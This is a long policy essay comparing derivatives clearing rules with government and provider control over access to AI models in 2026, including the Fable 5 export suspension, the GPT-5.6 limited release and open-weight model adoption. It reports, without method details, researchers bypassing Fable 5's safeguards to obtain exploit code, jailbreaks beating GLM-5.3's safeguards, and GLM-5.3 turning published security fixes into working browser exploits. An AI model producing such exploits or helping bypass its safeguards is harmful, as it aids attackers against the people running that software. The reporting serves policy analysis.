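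Most euro swaps go through LCH in London, which has been outside the EU's legal system since Britain left. EU banks can use it because the European Commission accepts British rules as equivalent to the EU's, currently until June 2028. The Commission could end their access. In a crisis, British authorities could also make decisions about euro swaps that nobody in the EU could overrule.

The EU's active account requirement applies to firms that have to clear their trades and hold large amounts of euro or zloty interest rate derivatives. These firms must keep a working account at a clearing house inside the EU. Each must have the contracts, staff and computer links needed to send all its new trades to that account and move many existing ones there, and must test these arrangements at least once a year.

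Firms with more than €6 billion of the relevant contracts outstanding also have to use the account. For each type of contract, they must clear at least five trades per reporting period in each of the categories they trade most. A bank that clears thousands of swaps in London could meet this requirement by clearing a few dozen trades in the EU.

The requirement has had a modest effect on market shares. In the second quarter of 2026, LCH cleared €71.2 trillion of euro swaps and its German rival Eurex cleared €5.15 trillion, or 6.7% of the total, according to Clarus' *Q2 2026 cleared rates swaps* (2026). Eurex's volume had doubled in a year and LCH's had grown by 28%, but LCH added about six times as much volume because it was already much larger. Eurex's share fell from 6.9% in the previous quarter, and Clarus suggests that the shift towards it may be ending.

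The rule can work even if the share is small, because a firm with a tested account can leave London even if it rarely uses the account. It is less certain that all firms could leave at once. Eurex's volume would grow nearly fifteenfold if all of LCH's euro business moved there, although many of LCH's users are outside the EU and could stay at LCH.

### Four American decisions about AI access

| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Authority | Means of challenge |
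|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for early government access to new models, 2 June | The president, with the head of the National Security Agency deciding which models it covers | Executive order | The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court |
| Ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Commerce Department | Export control law | Licence application or lawsuit |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the request of two White House offices | None cited, since it was a request | None |
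| Designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, February and March | President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth | Two procurement laws | Lawsuits in two courts |

The White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government helps choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

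The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, so customers who are denied access have no public standard to cite. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic points that were still unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

#### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

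Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of security partners. The Commerce Department's letter directing Anthropic to suspend access arrived three days later. It covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

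The concern turned out to come from a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, described the result as a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model the company tested could write the same code.

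The legal basis was also uncertain. The department used a type of letter that imposes an export licence requirement on a single company without warning. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a foreigner's question exports anything, because the user never receives the weights and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could argue that distillation lets users copy a model through its answers, but the same rules exempt the finished form of ordinary software, which skilled people can also reverse engineer.

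Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the authority plausible but untested. He pointed out that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

A legal technology company sued on 23 June, but Anthropic and the government settled their dispute through negotiation. On 26 June the department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had also promised to report security risks and coordinate future releases with the government. The department reserved the right to bring the controls back, according to Cybersecurity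 News (2026). Customers, who had no part in these talks, regained access on 1 July after nearly three weeks.

#### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. About 20 companies got access on 26 June. Commerce Department testers examined the model further, the government cleared it on 8 July, and OpenAI released it broadly the next day.

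OpenAI objected to making this kind of process "the long-term default". But it had agreed to the request, so there was no order to challenge in court. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat to other companies. OpenAI's reasons for agreeing are unknown, but any company would have noticed that the government had just made a competitor withdraw its best model.

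### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Department of War had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon dispute started when Anthropic asked for assurances that the department would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and the government rejected any restrictions, as Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

The government responded in February and March 2026 by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It ordered all federal agencies to permanently stop using the company's products and banned defence contractors from any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. The Justice Department later told a court that the ban was narrower and that contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers, according to the law firm Wiley's *ICYMI*.

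Hegseth had made the designations under two laws, and challenges under each went to a different court. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked one designation in March and ruled against the government in August. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the record justifying the government's actions as "slim". The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation in April and upheld it two to one in September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

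Metz reports that in the San Francisco case, Anthropic argued that the government was shutting it out for disagreeing with the administration. Because the two rulings concern different laws, one does not cancel the other, and the department can still keep Claude out of its supply chain. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

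A provider can oversee how people use a hosted model because it can restrict, update or withdraw the model at any time. The dispute shows that an army relying on the model has reason to fear those same powers. On this reasoning, the safest model for the army would be one that no provider could alter, but providers would then be unable to monitor its use.

### Power over users

A provider can use the same controls against a competitor or critic as against a criminal. It can also set conditions for access. Anthropic, for example, required users of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards. This was a sensible precaution, but a hospital that could not accept it had to do without the model.

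Governments gain power too, because instructing a few providers is much easier than instructing millions of users. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, predicts that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". The left-leaning Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other's. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders would have difficulty finding out if it did while the framework remains secret.

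The evidence of political favouritism in the June withdrawal is mixed. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, and that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. But the White House soon asked OpenAI for restrictions too, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls after Anthropic fixed the specific problem. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have taken similar action. The order may have responded to a real concern, but neither Anthropic nor its customers could test this because the government did not publish its reasons.

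Companies are also weaker when they face a government alone. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that without a common standard each company negotiates its own terms, and one that has just become a supply-chain risk is in a poor position to refuse. Companies could cite a shared standard when they resist government pressure, though it would not remove that pressure.

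### Moving the decision outside the company

Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access would centralise power in AI companies. He replied that someone else could decide who gets access. Governments could set rules for providers, just as they forbid shops from selling alcohol to children. Independent civil society bodies could set the standards instead. A shared hub could also host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use each one.

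Moving access decisions outside the company does not by itself make them fairer. In 2026, the Commerce Department's order took the choice away from Anthropic and gave it to officials who worked without a public standard. A shared hub would not have solved this problem, since the department could have sent the same letter to a hub in the United States. A civil society body could have judged whether Amazon's findings were serious, but the government would not have had to accept its opinion.

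Shevlane also suggested that providers could deny access to governments that want AI for political repression. Anthropic tried to impose a milder limit, ruling out mass surveillance, and lost a large customer as a result. Some may reasonably object to letting Anthropic decide, because voters choose a government but not the company's managers. A legislature could answer that objection by writing the limits on surveillance into law, which would bind the government whichever company supplied the model.

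His other reply is that publishing weights gives people freedom to use a model but no say in the rules for anyone else's use. He doubts that this freedom makes power more equal. Handcuffs are widely available, for example, but the police benefit from them most, and an employee cannot turn workplace surveillance software on the boss. This is a fair criticism of the idea that open weights make AI democratic. But someone who had downloaded a model before 12 June could still use it on 13 June, and a person facing exclusion may care more about that freedom than about having a say in the rules.

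Derivatives law suggests a better procedure. The EU requires clearing houses to set objective and transparent conditions for membership. If a clearing house turns away a firm that meets them, it must justify the refusal in writing, based on a full risk analysis. A similar rule for AI would have required the Commerce Department to explain what Fable 5 could do that other available models could not.

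Some evidence would have to stay secret, because publishing a way around a safeguard helps attackers, but a judge could examine it in private. In urgent cases, Congress could allow a temporary restriction that lapses after two weeks unless a court confirms it. The Center for American Progress proposes a similar system with a temporary power to restrict models, compulsory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

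### Countries that import AI

Foreign users had the least influence over the June order, although it was aimed at them. Staff at a hospital in France could not vote for the government that issued the order, and their own government had no formal part in the decision. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of the AI companies at the G7 summit that month, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the order.

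Even before the order, Leicht's *Cut Off* argued that access to the best models would become scarce outside the United States. Ordinary software costs little to supply to another customer, so its makers want as many customers as possible. Each additional user of an AI model requires a lot of computing power, and when that is short, serving one country can mean turning away another. Security concerns and fear of distillation give providers further reasons to be selective. Once the US government helps decide who gets access, it may also use that role as leverage in trade negotiations.

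Leicht proposes that other countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access. A company that broke its promise would be left with a data centre that had no power, which might discourage it from dropping a country for a richer customer. The arrangement would be less useful against a sudden government order, because Anthropic could not have honoured such a contract on 12 June without breaking American law. Leicht responds that companies with money at stake abroad would lobby against such orders, but lobbying takes time, and Fable 5 became unavailable within hours.

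Some countries want to build their own models. A group of British companies that includes BAE Systems plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and the European Commission has proposed a law to expand the computing available in the EU. Others adapt open-weight models, as Singapore's national programme has done with Alibaba's Qwen. The American framework doesn't cover open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and no government can withdraw a copy that a country already holds. But a country that adapts a foreign open model still depends on the developer for the next version, and it needs computers to run the one it has.

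The EU could require its banks to keep an active account because Eurex already offered much the same service as LCH. It could not have given European users of Fable 5 an equivalent alternative in June. The closest equivalent would be to require hospitals and other essential services to keep a less capable backup model on computers in Europe.

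## How derivatives activity moved outside the clearing rules

Many derivatives remain uncleared even though nobody has barred their users from clearing houses. Lawmakers never required clearing for most currency contracts, and some other contracts and users are poorly suited to it. Other trades are uncleared, or escaped some of the new rules, because firms restructured them. Only these restructured trades are evidence that the rules drove activity away.

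### How to recognise migration

Suppose a bank agrees 80 standard swaps and 20 bespoke ones a month and clears none of them. After a clearing mandate for standard swaps takes effect, it agrees and clears only 50 standard swaps a month. It also starts making 30 trades a month in another contract that carries the same interest rate risk but falls outside the mandate. Those 30 trades have moved outside the clearing rules. The 20 bespoke swaps have not, because the mandate never applied to them and the bank trades as many as before. If the other contract had not appeared, the bank would have made 30 fewer trades a month. That might be a drawback of the mandate, but no risk would have moved outside it.

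Studies of real markets also need a comparison group, because trading rises and falls for many reasons. The evidence for migration is stronger if activity covered by the rule changed when the rule took effect and similar activity outside it did not. Studies should also identify which rule firms were avoiding, because a trade could escape the platform rules and still be cleared.

### Currency contracts the rules left out

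Foreign exchange derivatives had a notional amount of $155 trillion in mid-2025, according to BIS, including $100 trillion in forwards and swaps maturing within a year. In a forward, two parties agree to exchange two currencies on a later date at a fixed rate. In a foreign exchange swap, they exchange two currencies and later reverse the exchange, with both rates fixed at the start.

The U.S. Treasury's *Determination of Foreign Exchange Swaps and Foreign Exchange Forwards* (2012) exempted these contracts from the American clearing and platform rules. It argued that their main danger is settlement risk, which clearing was poorly designed to handle. For example, an American brewer agrees to pay a bank $11 million for €10 million in three months, when its payment for German equipment is due. If the bank fails before then and the euro has risen to $1.15, the brewer must spend another $500,000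 to buy the euros elsewhere. The settlement risk is that the bank fails after taking the dollars but before delivering the euros, in which case the brewer could lose the whole $11 million.

Banks already had a defence against the larger loss, because some settlement systems release one currency only if the other party has paid too. The biggest, CLS, estimated that it settled more than half of the foreign exchange swaps and forwards that carried this risk. CLS does not protect the brewer against the $500,000 loss, but the Treasury considered losses of that kind a smaller problem because the contracts are short. About 68% matured within a week and 98% within a year, while interest rate swaps generally last between two and thirty years. A clearing house that also guaranteed settlement would need access to very large sums in many currencies, and the Treasury knew of no institution that could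 provide them.

Of the 26 comment letters on the Treasury's proposal, 11 generally opposed it. The economist Darrell Duffie and the campaign group Better Markets argued that these contracts carry significant counterparty risk. Short maturities weaken that objection but do not remove it, because a bank can fail in the same week that an exchange rate jumps. Other opponents feared that firms would disguise complex trades as exempt ones. The Treasury replied that the exemption was narrow and that firms would still have to report these trades to regulators. The exemption does not cover currency options or currency swaps with floating interest payments, for example.

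The exempt contracts did not migrate, since most were uncleared before the reforms and stayed that way. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Has Dodd-Frank Improved or Impeded Swap Markets?* (2026), the law professor Ilya Beylin finds that the six largest US banking groups reduced the notional amount of their interest rate and credit default swaps while their currency and equity swaps grew. These figures could suggest migration, but a currency forward is a poor substitute for an interest rate swap. Commodity swaps also shrank, although they had no clearing mandate, and the decline in interest rate swaps at JPMorgan and Bank of America began well before the new rules. Compression probably explains part of the fall too.

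### Rebuilding a swap from options

Regulators worried that firms would build the equivalent of a standard swap from contracts outside the clearing mandate. One way is to combine two swaptions, which are options to enter a swap. A client buys the right to pay a fixed rate of 4% and sells the dealer the right to make the client pay 4%. On the chosen date, the client uses its option if rates are above 4%, and the dealer uses the other if they are below. When the two sides settle in cash, the client gains or loses about as much as it would have on an ordinary 4% swap starting that day.

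In its 2018 evaluation, the Financial Stability Board used its survey of dealers' prices to compare this synthetic swap with an ordinary ten-year swap. It found little benefit in using the synthetic version. Firms that did not have to post initial margin could still save money by leaving either kind of swap uncleared, but options were an awkward way to do it.

The Board gave several other reasons why evasion did not appear widespread. Dealers are on one side of most interest rate and credit default swaps, and they would lose opportunities for netting and compression if they moved trades into unusual contracts. These contracts are also harder to sell and usually have a wider gap between buying and selling prices. A large firm that has already paid to set up clearing gains little by splitting its business in two, and it risks punishment if regulators catch it evading the mandate. This evidence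 is indirect because the Board priced one possible way to disguise a trade but did not count how many firms used it or any other.

### Energy swaps that became futures

Osipovich reports in *Futurisation worries end-users of OTC energy derivatives* that the American exchange company ICE converted about 800 energy swap contracts into futures on 15 October 2012. CME made a similar change to about 500 contracts the same day. A future can carry much the same risk as a swap, but it has standard terms and trades on an exchange under older rules.

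ICE (2012) said its customers wanted the regulatory certainty of futures while the swap rules were still changing. National Law Review's *ICE Announces Conversion of Cleared OTC Energy Products to Futures* adds that traders could keep using similar products while avoiding the more expensive requirements of the Dodd-Frank Act. The timing and the motive both suggest that the new rules caused the move to futures.

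The clearing mandate applied only to certain interest rate and credit contracts, so firms that moved from energy swaps to futures were not escaping it. ICE was already clearing the energy swaps it converted, and it cleared the futures that replaced them, so the trades moved between two cleared markets that the CFTC oversaw. According to Davis Polk's *Regulation Through Substitution as Policy Tool*, supporters saw a welcome move to more transparent markets, while opponents saw firms thwarting what Congress intended. Both descriptions fit, since a firm can avoid one set of rules by moving to a market that has strict rules of its own.

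The change could still increase risk if it reduced margin, which was on the agenda for a public discussion of the shift in January 2013, according to the CFTC's *Release Number 6500-13*. Suppose a clearing house assumes it needs five days to close a failed member's swaps but only two to close equivalent futures. By the square-root rule used earlier, margin on the futures would be:

√(2 ÷ 5) ≈ 63% of margin on the swaps

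That discount is reasonable if futures are easier to sell in a crisis, but otherwise the clearing house has collected too little.

Lower margin on futures did not end the use of swaps, and large investment firms interviewed for *Futures will not beat swaps on margin alone, say buy-side firms* expected swaps to remain popular. The standard terms of futures are a disadvantage for a company whose loan payments fall on different dates, because its gains on the future may not match its losses on the loan.

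Beylin's data on banks outside the 50 largest are also evidence against a general move to futures. These banks are too small to be dealers and presumably use interest rate derivatives mainly to hedge. Swaps averaged 63% of the notional amount of their hedging contracts before 2013 and 73% afterwards. If the new rules had led many of these banks to switch to futures, options or forwards, the share of swaps should have fallen.

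### Trades booked in London

The shift was clearest in trading between dealers. The CFTC's July 2013 guidance applied many of its swap rules according to whether a party was a "U.S. person". A U.S. bank's foreign subsidiary generally did not count as one, even if the bank owned all of it. The rules could still apply to the subsidiary if the bank guaranteed its trades, so banks removed the guarantees.

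The Reuters investigation *U.S. Banks Book Trades Abroad to Bypass U.S. Regulation* (Levinson, 2015) cites a lawyer's estimate that the five biggest US banks had changed hundreds of thousands of contracts by mid-2014. US banks' recorded monthly trading of euro interest rate swaps with other dealers fell nearly 90%, from over $1 trillion in January 2013 to $125 billion in August 2014. The banks were still trading as much as before, but trades by their London subsidiaries were now counted as European banks' trades.

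Beylin (2020), in *Designing Regulation for Mobile Financial Markets*, used three datasets to distinguish relocation from a real decline in trading. Trading between dealers in the United States fell by nearly half. The worldwide swap activity of US banks held steady, so they had not left the business. Trading with American customers did not fall either. Those customers are a useful comparison group because a trade with an American pension fund stays under US rules wherever the bank books it, unless the fund moves too.

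Bank executives gave Levinson another explanation, saying that European trading venues were refusing to deal with firms that might bring them under US rules and that foreign clients were threatening to go elsewhere. This may well be true, but the US rules would still be the reason the activity moved.

The main rule banks were avoiding was probably the duty to trade on electronic platforms, not the clearing mandate. Benos and colleagues conclude that dealers moved their euro trading to avoid this duty because more open competition would have reduced their market power. Dealers had good reasons to keep clearing wherever they booked their trades. German dealers, for example, cleared trades with one another before the EU required it.

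The industry's defence was partly right. ISDA's *A decent weekend. Not much going on…* pointed out that regulators in other countries still covered the trades, and said there was little or no difference between major jurisdictions on clearing, reporting and margin. It overstated the similarity on clearing, since the EU's mandate began only in June 2016. Until then, a London subsidiary trading with a French bank could leave a swap uncleared. US authorities still had some oversight, because banks had to report swaps to a central database and the Federal Reserve supervised their worldwide operations.

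Fox Business' *CFTC Looks to Close Swaps Loophole for Large Banks* describes a later proposal by the CFTC to apply its rules to an unguaranteed subsidiary if the American parent included the subsidiary's results in its own accounts. A bank can delete a guarantee from a contract much more easily than it can remove a subsidiary from its accounts.

Griffith (2014), in *Substituted Compliance and Systemic Risk*, recognised that banks might escape one country's rules by moving derivatives from New York to London and then to Singapore or Hong Kong. But he warned against adopting the same rules everywhere to prevent this, arguing that uniform rules would expose every country to the same mistake. Beylin suggests that the United States could instead limit how far a foreign subsidiary's losses can reach its American parent. Other countries would not have to agree, but several US agencies would have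 to cooperate and keep to the limit in a crisis.

### Staying below the thresholds

A firm can also avoid a clearing mandate by keeping its positions below the threshold. In the EU, a financial firm must clear its interest rate derivatives if its positions in them exceed €3 billion, and its credit derivatives if those exceed €1 billion. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the figure compared with each threshold is the average of month-end positions over a year, across the whole corporate group.

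This makes avoidance difficult. Suppose a group holds €3.6 billion of interest rate derivatives for eleven months and cuts them to €2 billion just before its annual calculation. Its average is:

(11 × 3.6 + 2) ÷ 12 ≈ €3.5 billion

A firm above the limit still has to clear its trades, even if it splits the position between two subsidiaries. To get below the limit, it would have to hold a smaller position for much of the year.

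Firms below the clearing thresholds account for very little activity. Markets Media's *FCA Analyses Clearing Thresholds* reports on a sample of British data in which a clearing duty for 13.8% of active financial firms would cover 99.8% of interest rate activity. For credit derivatives, 17% of firms accounted for 98.8%. Even if every smaller financial firm were deliberately staying below the threshold, together they could be keeping only about 0.2% of interest rate activity out of clearing. Researchers could test whether any firms do this by checking for an unusual number just below the threshold.

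EU law has since added a test that counts only uncleared positions, and ESMA (2026) proposed new limits for it. A manufacturer close to the new limit can therefore get below it by clearing some trades voluntarily. This is a much better incentive than rewarding it for hedging less. For financial firms, the old total, which also counts cleared trades, remains as a backstop, according to Finance Magnates.

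The United States exempts banks with less than $10 billion in assets from its clearing rules. Beylin compared these banks with larger ones outside the top 50. Before 2013, swaps' share of hedging contracts was 12.4 percentage points higher at the larger banks. Afterwards the gap averaged 12.7 points, so the rules seem to have made no difference on average. But the larger banks' use of swaps began to decline in early 2016, around the time that margin rules arrived, and by late 2018 the exempt banks used swaps more than the larger banks did. The margin rules may have had some effect that doesn't show up in the averages.

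### Contracts and users that clearing suits badly

Some firms kept trades uncleared because clearing offered them little. Clearing houses reject many bespoke contracts, and firms with one-sided positions have few offsetting trades to net.

Banks are also less willing to clear for such firms. Of 44 clients in the Financial Stability Board's survey, 68% reported problems such as losing an account or having difficulty opening one. Banks had restricted cleared trading for 70%, for example by capping their margin or notional amount. Clients expected it to take 6.7 months on average to set up a new clearing arrangement, while banks typically gave less than three months' notice before ending one. A firm with a single clearing bank therefore had good reason to value contracts it could trade without a clearing bank.

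Most firms made little use of clearing where it was optional. In the survey, 43% of clients voluntarily cleared some contracts outside the mandate, but four-fifths of those clients did so for less than 20% of their activity.

A firm could customize a contract solely to escape the clearing mandate. *OTC Premia* (Cenedese, Ranaldo and Vasios, 2018) examined 101,051 dollar interest rate swaps reported in Britain between December 2014 and February 2016, before the European mandate took effect, and excluded American firms, which already had to clear. The uncleared swaps were smaller and less standard than the cleared ones, and the parties tended to have weaker credit. Since no firm in this sample had a mandate to avoid, unusual terms alone are poor evidence of evasion.

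In the same data, firms cleared about 90% of the notional amount and 85% of the trades even though no law required it. This makes it less likely that moving dealers' trades to London took most of them out of clearing, although the study covers dollar swaps and the best-documented move was in euros.

### What uncleared trades cost

Clients paid more for swaps that stayed outside central clearing. Cenedese and colleagues found that a client buying protection against rising interest rates agreed to a fixed rate about 8 basis points (0.08 percentage points) higher if the swap was uncleared, which adds $8,000 a year on a $10 million swap. The difference fell by at least half, and sometimes disappeared, if the parties exchanged initial margin.

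Much of the difference comes from dealers charging clients for credit risk and for the extra capital that uncleared swaps require. Cenedese and colleagues found that riskier client banks paid more and that trades exempt from the relevant capital charges had no extra cost. Dealers did not charge one another the premium, and clients got no matching discount when they received the fixed rate, which suggests that dealers' bargaining power also mattered.

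An uncleared swap can have a worse price and still be cheaper overall. Suppose that clearing each $10 million swap costs a company $5,000 a year to fund its margin, and that its bank also charges a minimum clearing fee of $50,000 a year. Leaving the swaps uncleared costs $8,000 each. With *n* swaps, clearing is cheaper when:

8,000*n* > 5,000*n* + 50,000

The company needs at least 17 swaps before clearing saves it money. A company with only two has a good financial reason not to clear them, unrelated to hiding risk.

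The margin rules for uncleared trades removed much of what larger firms gained by avoiding clearing. If a clearing house requires $2.5 million of initial margin on a $100 million swap, and funding that margin costs 2% a year, a firm that can trade uncleared without initial margin saves $50,000 a year. Under the ten-day standard, the uncleared swap requires about $3.5 million of margin, which costs $70,000 a year to fund. That is $20,000 more than clearing, before fees and price differences.

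The initial margin that large participants hold on uncleared derivatives rose 22% during 2025, from $431.2 billion to $524.7 billion, according to ISDA. The notional amount of the whole market grew by 20.7% that year, and the cleared share of interest rate derivatives rose slightly. The increase in margin is therefore better evidence that uncleared trades have substantial collateral behind them than that firms are abandoning clearing houses.

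Cenedese and colleagues found that firms traded significantly more outside clearing houses when markets were under stress, apparently to avoid rising margin requirements. A clearing mandate limits this for standard contracts, but firms that trade exempt contracts can still avoid clearing when they most need its protection.

### How much risk moved

| Route | Best evidence of scale | Where the risk went |
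|---|---|---|
| Swaps rebuilt from options | No sign of widespread use | It would stay between the two parties |
| Energy swaps turned into futures | About 800 types of contract at ICE | Another cleared market |
| Trades booked through unguaranteed subsidiaries | US banks' recorded euro trading with dealers fell by nearly 90% | Foreign subsidiaries of the same banks, probably with most trades still cleared |
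| Positions kept below a threshold | At most about 0.2% of interest rate activity by financial firms in a British sample | It would stay between the two parties |

The notional amounts greatly overstate how much risk moved. Booking a swap in London changes which company signs the contract, but the American parent still owns that company. Suppose a London subsidiary with $2 billion of capital loses $3 billion. If the parent has not guaranteed the subsidiary's debts, it may refuse to pay the last $1 billion, leaving the subsidiary's trading partners with that loss. But the parent still loses its $2 billion investment, and it may pay the rest to protect its reputation.

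Clients seem to have expected this support, or had too little bargaining power to demand compensation for losing the guarantee. Investors told Levinson that removing guarantees had little effect on what they paid. One hedge fund's lawyer said JP Morgan had told the fund to sign the new contract or find another bank.

No public data show how much exposure, after netting and collateral, banks moved to their subsidiaries, or how much of it they stopped clearing. The available evidence suggests that the move weakened American control over how banks traded much more than it reduced clearing. The overall cleared share of interest rate derivatives has also held steady since 2017, which would be surprising if banks were moving large amounts of risk out of clearing.

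Lawmakers left a larger risk outside the clearing rules from the start. At the end of 2025, foreign exchange derivatives made up about 18% of the whole derivatives market by notional amount and 21% by market value, so notional amounts do not overstate their share. These figures include longer currency swaps and options as well as exempt contracts. Market value leaves out settlement risk, which can briefly put the full sum at stake. Equity swaps are a much smaller market, but the failure of the investment firm Archegos in 2021 showed that one client's uncleared positions can cause banks heavy losses.

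## How AI use moves outside monitored platforms

Running an AI model at home takes hardware and some skill, and usually gives weaker answers than a hosted model. No rule adds a further burden, whereas margin rules make uncleared swaps more expensive.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in December 2026, has about 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Even compressed to half a byte per weight, it takes up 1.5 terabytes, nearly fifty times the memory of a 32-gigabyte graphics card. People with less equipment have to use smaller models, which are less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models on a widely used index of ability. The best open-weight model of any size trailed the leading closed model by three points, the best that fits on a single server trailed it by ten, and the best that fits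 on a single graphics chip trailed it by 23.

Lack of skill is an obstacle to using open models, even for professional developers. In a survey for Mozilla, 51% of developers had put an open model into a working product, and 63% had done so with a closed model. Developers who had given up on open models complained of cost about as often as those who still used them, but the two groups differed in how often they mentioned the practical work of running a model.

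A user can avoid most of this work by buying access to an open-weight model from a hosting company, and may save money too. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. But the hosting company can see the requests, so the user has only moved from one monitored channel to another.

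### How far behind open-weight models are

On general benchmarks, the best open-weight model is about three months behind the best closed model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open model's score on a combined index and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

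Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag measured by this method grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model. The method also leaves out models that laboratories have not released, so the lag behind the true frontier is probably longer.

The measured lag of open models depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers may have prepared their models for the public questions.

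Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, and Moonshot had not yet published K3.1 Pro's weights. In July AISI had found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so the higher October figure does not mean the gap had widened again.

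### Why a lag only delays misuse

An attacker only needs a model that can do a particular job. Suppose breaking into a hospital's network takes a model with a score of 160. Once an open-weight model reaches 160, a criminal can use it for the break-in, even if hosted models have reached 180 by then. A constant lag of a few months between hosted and open-weight models therefore delays each new danger by that long but doesn't prevent it.

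The months before a downloadable model catches up can still be valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September anyone could download GLM-5.3, which had a similar ability to build complete attacks. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI also scored GLM-5.3 only five points below Mythos Preview.

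AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders. The delay made a hospital safer when GLM-5.3 came out only if the hospital had installed the resulting fixes before August.

Security fixes can also help attackers, because a change to a program shows where its flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what each fix repaired and built attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. If a user had visited a malicious web page, an attacker could have read the files on their computer. Finding flaws faster therefore helps most if the fixes also reach users faster.

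### Why people use open-weight models

Open-weight models became much more popular during 2026. Vercel runs a gateway through which developers send requests to many companies' models, and measures use in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) put open-weight models at 11% of tokens in April and 29% in June. Their share then rose to 36% in July and 56% in August, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026). On OpenRouter, a similar service, DeepSeek took first place by number of requests in August after Google had held it for 51 weeks.

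Every request through a gateway goes to a model on some company's servers, so this growth is not evidence that people are leaving monitored channels. The 56% is also not a share of the whole market, because it leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and anyone who runs a model at home.

Price explains much of the growth. In July open-weight models processed 36% of the gateway's tokens but received only about 9% of the money, according to Vercel. The average price of an open-weight token, as a fraction of the price of a closed one, was therefore:

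(0.09 ÷ 0.36) ÷ (0.91 ÷ 0.64) ≈ 0.18

That is less than a fifth, although part of the difference may come from developers sending harder tasks to expensive models. The July shift was mostly in consumer products. DeepSeek's share of the tokens used by personal assistants more than tripled in a month, while Google's fell by more than half. A company that switches its assistant to a cheaper model is cutting costs and has no obvious reason to hide what it is doing.

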